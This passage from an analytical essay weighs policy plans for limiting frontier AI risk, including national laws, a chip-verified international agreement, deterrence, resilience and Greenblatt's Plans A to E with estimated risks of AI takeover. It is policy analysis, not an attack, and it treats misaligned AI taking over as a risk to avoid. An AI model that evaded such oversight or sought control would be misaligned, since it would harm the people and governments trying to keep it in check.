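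Secret violations are harder to deal with. Suppose a company would gain $2 billion by skipping a required pause, and inspectors would catch it one time in four. A fine would deter the company only if it exceeded $8 billion. If inspectors caught three violations in four, a fine of about $2.7 billion would be enough. The power to block a model helps more than a fine because it can remove the gain.

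Regulators could also limit how developers use their computing power. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project suggests requiring developers to use 80% of their computing for customers and no more than 20% for research. Inspectors could check this more easily than they could judge whether a model was dangerous, though a company might try to disguise research as work for customers.

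The biggest gap in a national law is that it doesn't bind developers abroad. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Kokotajlo is more hopeful because, he says, Chinese progress largely builds on American progress, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it.

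Both could be right for a while. A Chinese company that relied on American methods might catch up in six months and then slow down, because it would have nobody left to copy. But if it could advance on its own, an American law would eventually leave the most capable models with companies that American inspectors couldn't visit. Congress might then repeal the law to compete. If every company in the world wanted to race, the law would hold back the American ones for as long as the government was willing to let foreign ones gain on them.

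### An international agreement verified through chips

Scher and colleagues of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) want to close this gap with an agreement led by the United States and China. It would prohibit training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, while smaller ones would need neither. Training DeepSeek's R1 model took about 4 × 10^24 operations. Developers could still sell existing models but would have to stop training new ones at that scale, possibly for decades.

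Governments would enforce the limit by controlling AI chips. Frontier training takes thousands of these chips, and few factories can make them. Officials would find existing chips through supply records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers, and would track new ones as factories produced them. Monitors would then check whether each data center was running existing models or training new ones. A company that refused to take part would need unmonitored chips to exceed the limit. If a country refused, the members would use export controls and sanctions against it and, if necessary, disrupt its project.

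The agreement therefore protects much better against defection by a single company than by a country. Scher and colleagues think that if only the United States and China took part, with no enforcement elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

A secret project could break the limit with little equipment. A modern AI chip can sustain roughly 4 × 10^14 operations per second during training, so 1,000 hidden chips would reach 10^24 operations in about a month. One such run would not produce superintelligence, since companies have already trained larger models. But researchers keep getting more capability from the same number of operations, so a limit that is safe now may not be safe in ten years. The agreement would also restrict that research, which is probably the hardest part to verify because a new idea would not show up in electricity records. Inspectors would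 have to rely largely on interviews and whistleblowers.

The AI Futures Project recommends Plan A, in which the United States and China would agree to a "verified slowdown", according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Companies would keep training models, but only up to a capability limit that the two governments would raise together, and superintelligence would arrive in 2040. The companies would have to publish their research methods and let foreign auditors into their data centers.

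Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author wrote parts of the scenario, reports an estimate that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. A country that hid the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare, and Kokotajlo puts the initial hardware cost at under $10 billion. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a generally favorable review, is less confident that governments could suppress secret projects, because the estimate depends on guesses about how much computing power such a project would need. It also expects leading companies to dislike the plan because openness would reduce their market share.

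Katzke and Futerman think that states could manage with weaker verification. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and its rival gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. For the same reason, they see little need for enforcement.

They expect inspectors to be able to tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI, which would let a state prove it is complying without revealing military secrets. This assumption looks weaker now that companies speed up AI research with the same models they sell to ordinary customers.

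An international agreement is most vulnerable to open withdrawal by a leading country. Astral Codex Ten points out that Russia and the United States let their last major nuclear arms treaty lapse in 2026, three years after tensions over Ukraine led to its suspension, and that the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. Factories would keep making chips during a slowdown, so countries that started racing again might have 10 or even 100 times as much computing power as before it. Kokotajlo wants data centers built after the deal to be destroyed if it collapses. That would limit the damage only if the destruction worked and didn't start a war.

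Ryan Greenblatt, one of the forecasters behind Plan A, argues in Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that verification and openness would be useful even if governments carried out the rest of the plan badly. Nate Soares of MIRI doubts that the plan would work as written. He thinks people working with AI would probably reach wrong answers about how to align it, but that the attempt might convince world leaders to stop development altogether. AI 2040 also considers a full halt but does not recommend it, partly on the grounds that such an agreement would probably be unstable.

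### Deterrence between states

Some strategists assume that states will race. They argue that a state about to dominate the world with AI, or to lose control of its AI, endangers every other state, so its rivals could threaten to sabotage its AI projects with cyberattacks or by destroying data centers. This plan doesn't require developers to agree to anything, because a government that feared such an attack would have its own reason to restrain the companies on its territory.

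Deterrence requires rivals to see how far a project has advanced, so a company that hid its best model might escape it. Deterrence also does little when several companies in different countries advance together, because none would be about to dominate the others, even though any of them could lose control of its AI.

Sabotage only delays a project, and the victim may retaliate. Katzke and Futerman note that an attacker might use cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited. Deterrence would rely on several governments' judgment in a crisis instead of a developer's willingness to pause. That judgment may be no more reliable, and a failure of deterrence could do far more harm.

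### Making society more resilient

Resilience plans are meant to limit the damage that dangerous AI can do. Hospitals can keep backups of their records, software makers can fix flaws faster, and companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer has requested part of a dangerous virus. These measures help regardless of which developer defected and whether it did so openly. They would also help against a stolen model that nobody could recall.

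But many resilience measures are slow to put in place and need cooperation from thousands of organizations outside the AI industry. *The current bottleneck is political will not research*, a 2026 essay by the head of a think tank, criticizes the United States for still not requiring DNA screening, although experts have long recommended it and the government's own AI Action Plan mentioned it. Resilience also works better against people misusing AI than against an AI system that can outthink the defenders. It makes the other plans less risky but can't replace them.

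### How much safety willingness buys

Planners can also start from the existing level of willingness and look for the best plan it allows. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes five such plans. Its Plan A resembles the later scenario of that name. Greenblatt's estimates of the risk of AI takeover under Plans B and C fall between those for A and D.

| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time for safety work | Estimated risk of AI takeover |
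|---|---|---|---|
| A | Major governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years | 7% |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years | Between A and D |
| C | The leading company | 2 to 9 months | Between A and D |
| D | A small team inside the company | Very little, with limited computing | About 45% |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost none | 75% |

These are one forecaster's judgments, and they have already changed. The think tank essay reports that Greenblatt's more recent estimate is about 19% for Plan A and still about 45% for Plan D. Kokotajlo gives roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even under Plan A. The working notes for AI 2040 call takeover arguably the most likely outcome of Plan C, which is a more pessimistic view than an estimate below 45%.

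Greenblatt nevertheless recommended working mainly on Plans C and D, because Plan A, the safest, is unlikely. Kokotajlo's team puts the chance of something like Plan A at 5% to 20%, according to Rodriguez and Cox. Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained* reports 3% to 15% for such a plan and 25% to 50% for Plan D.

Suppose Plan D has a 40% chance of happening. Safety work that lowered the risk under that plan from 45% to 38.5% would reduce the overall risk by 2.6 percentage points. Making Plan A 10 points more likely and Plan D 10 points less likely would reduce it by the same amount, according to the newer estimates. The choice between them therefore depends on which is easier. The think tank essay argues that Greenblatt's framework treats political will as fixed, when advocates could try to increase it. Its author runs an organization that does this kind of advocacy, and says readers should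 discount the argument accordingly.

### A careless company with a few careful staff

Under Plan D, the company's leaders won't slow down, but perhaps ten employees are trying to make its AI safer. Buck Shlegeris, who works with Greenblatt at the research group Redwood Research, considered this case in *Ten people on the inside* (2025). The ten would take precautions that barely slowed the company's work, using whatever time and computing power it allowed them.

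This plan doesn't depend on rivals signing anything, so it can continue even when every company races. But it helps only at companies that have such a team, and management must be willing to give the team access and tolerate its advice. The two OpenAI employees who warned executives about poor monitoring apparently didn't even get the monitoring improved.

Shlegeris, quoted in the think tank essay, says he once thought preventing misaligned AI would take brilliant new insights. He now thinks a list of about 40 measures, none of which seems very hard, could remove much of the problem. But he has become much more pessimistic about how many of these measures companies have "the time/appetite to do". If he is right, even the least demanding plan depends more on companies' willingness than on research.

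### Levers that need no willingness

Outsiders can put pressure on a developer without its consent. Restricting its supply of chips is probably the strongest way to do this, because few companies control that supply. Nvidia and Huawei design AI chips, and Astral Codex Ten names TSMC, Intel and SMIC among the few manufacturers able to produce them. The United States has used export controls to limit Chinese developers' access to advanced chips, but nobody has withheld chips from an American developer to make it safer. Nvidia signed the White House accord, but the accord doesn't require it to stop supplying companies that ignore it. Withholding chips also takes time to work, because a developer keeps the ones it already has. China can also make some of its own chips.

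A company that rents computing is easier to stop, because a cloud provider could cut it off much faster than a chipmaker could stop it by withholding new equipment. Anthropic, for example, is a major customer of Musk's data centers. But there is no well-known case of a cloud provider cutting off a frontier developer over safety, and the provider would lose revenue by doing so. It would also do little to Google or Meta, which own large data centers.

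Liability lets courts make a developer pay for harm even if it never accepted a safety rule. But no company could pay for a true catastrophe. Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading. If its AI caused $10 trillion in damage, its shareholders would bear less than a fifth of the cost, because they can lose no more than the value of their shares. The compulsory insurance Trout suggests would collect some of the money in advance, but it is only a proposal.

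Large customers could refuse to buy from developers that fail an audit. But a customer powerful enough to change a developer's behavior may want fewer constraints. In the clearest use of this power so far, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company kept its limits on military use.

Staff have used their leverage repeatedly, for example when Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI and when more than 1,200 employees signed the letter on pacing. Neither action clearly delayed a model. When worried employees leave, the company also loses the people most likely to object next time.

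Employees are more useful for exposing secret violations. Suppose 50 people know that their company is breaking a rule, and each has a 5% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, there is about a 92% chance that at least one will. If only ten people know, the chance falls to about 40%. A company could improve its chances of keeping the secret by telling few people and choosing loyal ones, though it would be hard to run a very large project that way. Kokotajlo recommends stronger protections for whistleblowers, which would make each person more likely to report a violation.

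### Whether compulsion only moves the premise

One objection applies to all the plans that rely on compulsion. Instead of assuming that companies will constrain themselves, they assume that a government will be willing to constrain them, which is also doubtful because the companies spend heavily to influence it.

Governments' record so far gives the objection some support. The think tank essay counts 40 members of the US Congress who have publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, about 7% of the total, though the number has been doubling roughly every five and a half months. It also cites Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, which found that 84 of the European Commission's 97 senior meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

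The best reply is that a plan that needs consent only once is more likely to last than one that needs it continually. A law, for example, stays in force until someone repeals it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company must decide four times a year whether to accept a costly constraint, and accepts it 95% of the time. The chance that it accepts every time for five years is about 36% (0.95^20). If a law has a 5% chance of repeal each year, its chance of lasting five years is about 77%. A law with at least a 47% chance of passing would then be more likely to hold for five years than the company's promise. If five companies all had to keep such promises, the chance that they all would is about 0.6%, and even a law with a 1% chance of passing would do better. The calculation favors the law because it treats every choice as independent and assumes that companies obey the law.

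Governments also have to consent more than once. Officials must decide whether to sue under SB 53, for example, and would have to keep renewing any order to stop a model under the FRONTIER Act. A determined industry could lobby against each decision.

Legislators can reduce this problem by requiring developers to get permission before they train or use a dangerous model. The developer then can't proceed if officials do nothing, so lobbyists have to win approval for the model. If officials must instead issue an order to stop the model, the developer can continue until they act, and lobbyists only have to prevent the order.

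Governments may also have their own reasons to act. The AI Futures Project thinks China might accept a verified slowdown because it is behind and an enforced tie would improve its position. The United States would have to give up more of its lead, which would probably make its government uneasy, according to the review of Plan A. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* asks why a government that believed superintelligence was so dangerous would leave it to private companies. Nationalization would remove the need for companies' consent, but it would give more power to whoever ran the government.

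### The plans against the four failures

The table gives a judgment of how each plan fares. "Holds" means the plan would still reduce the danger considerably, assuming everyone it relies on besides developers does their part.

| Plan | One developer never signs | A signatory cheats in secret | The leader openly drops the rule | All race | What has to replace willingness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
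| Restraint by one company | Starts, but achieves little unless the careful company leads | Fails unless staff or evaluators report it | Fails; published research remains | Never starts | A law that fixes the pause |
| Agreement among companies | Fails at signing, or gives the outsider an advantage | Holds only with inspection and penalties | Fails; shared tests may remain | Never starts | A government that can stop refusers |
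| National law with power to block models | Holds at home, not abroad | Depends on inspectors and whistleblowers | Holds if officials act | Holds at home until the government gives way | Inspection, penalties and a default of no permission |
| International agreement verified through chips | Holds against a company; weaker against a country | Probably holds for some years if most chips are found | Holds against a company; fails if a leading country withdraws | Holds only if governments still enforce it | Control of chips and lasting consent from states |
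| Deterrence between states | May hold if rivals can see the project | Fails if the project stays hidden | May hold, with a risk of war | May hold, with a greater risk of war | Credible threats and good judgment in a crisis |
| Resilience | Helps somewhat | Helps somewhat | Helps somewhat | Helps somewhat, but may be too slow | Public money and rules for other industries |
| A few careful staff | Helps only where such a team exists | Helps if the team knows and can act | Continues if managers tolerate it | Continues, with high risk remaining | Protected staff with access and computing |
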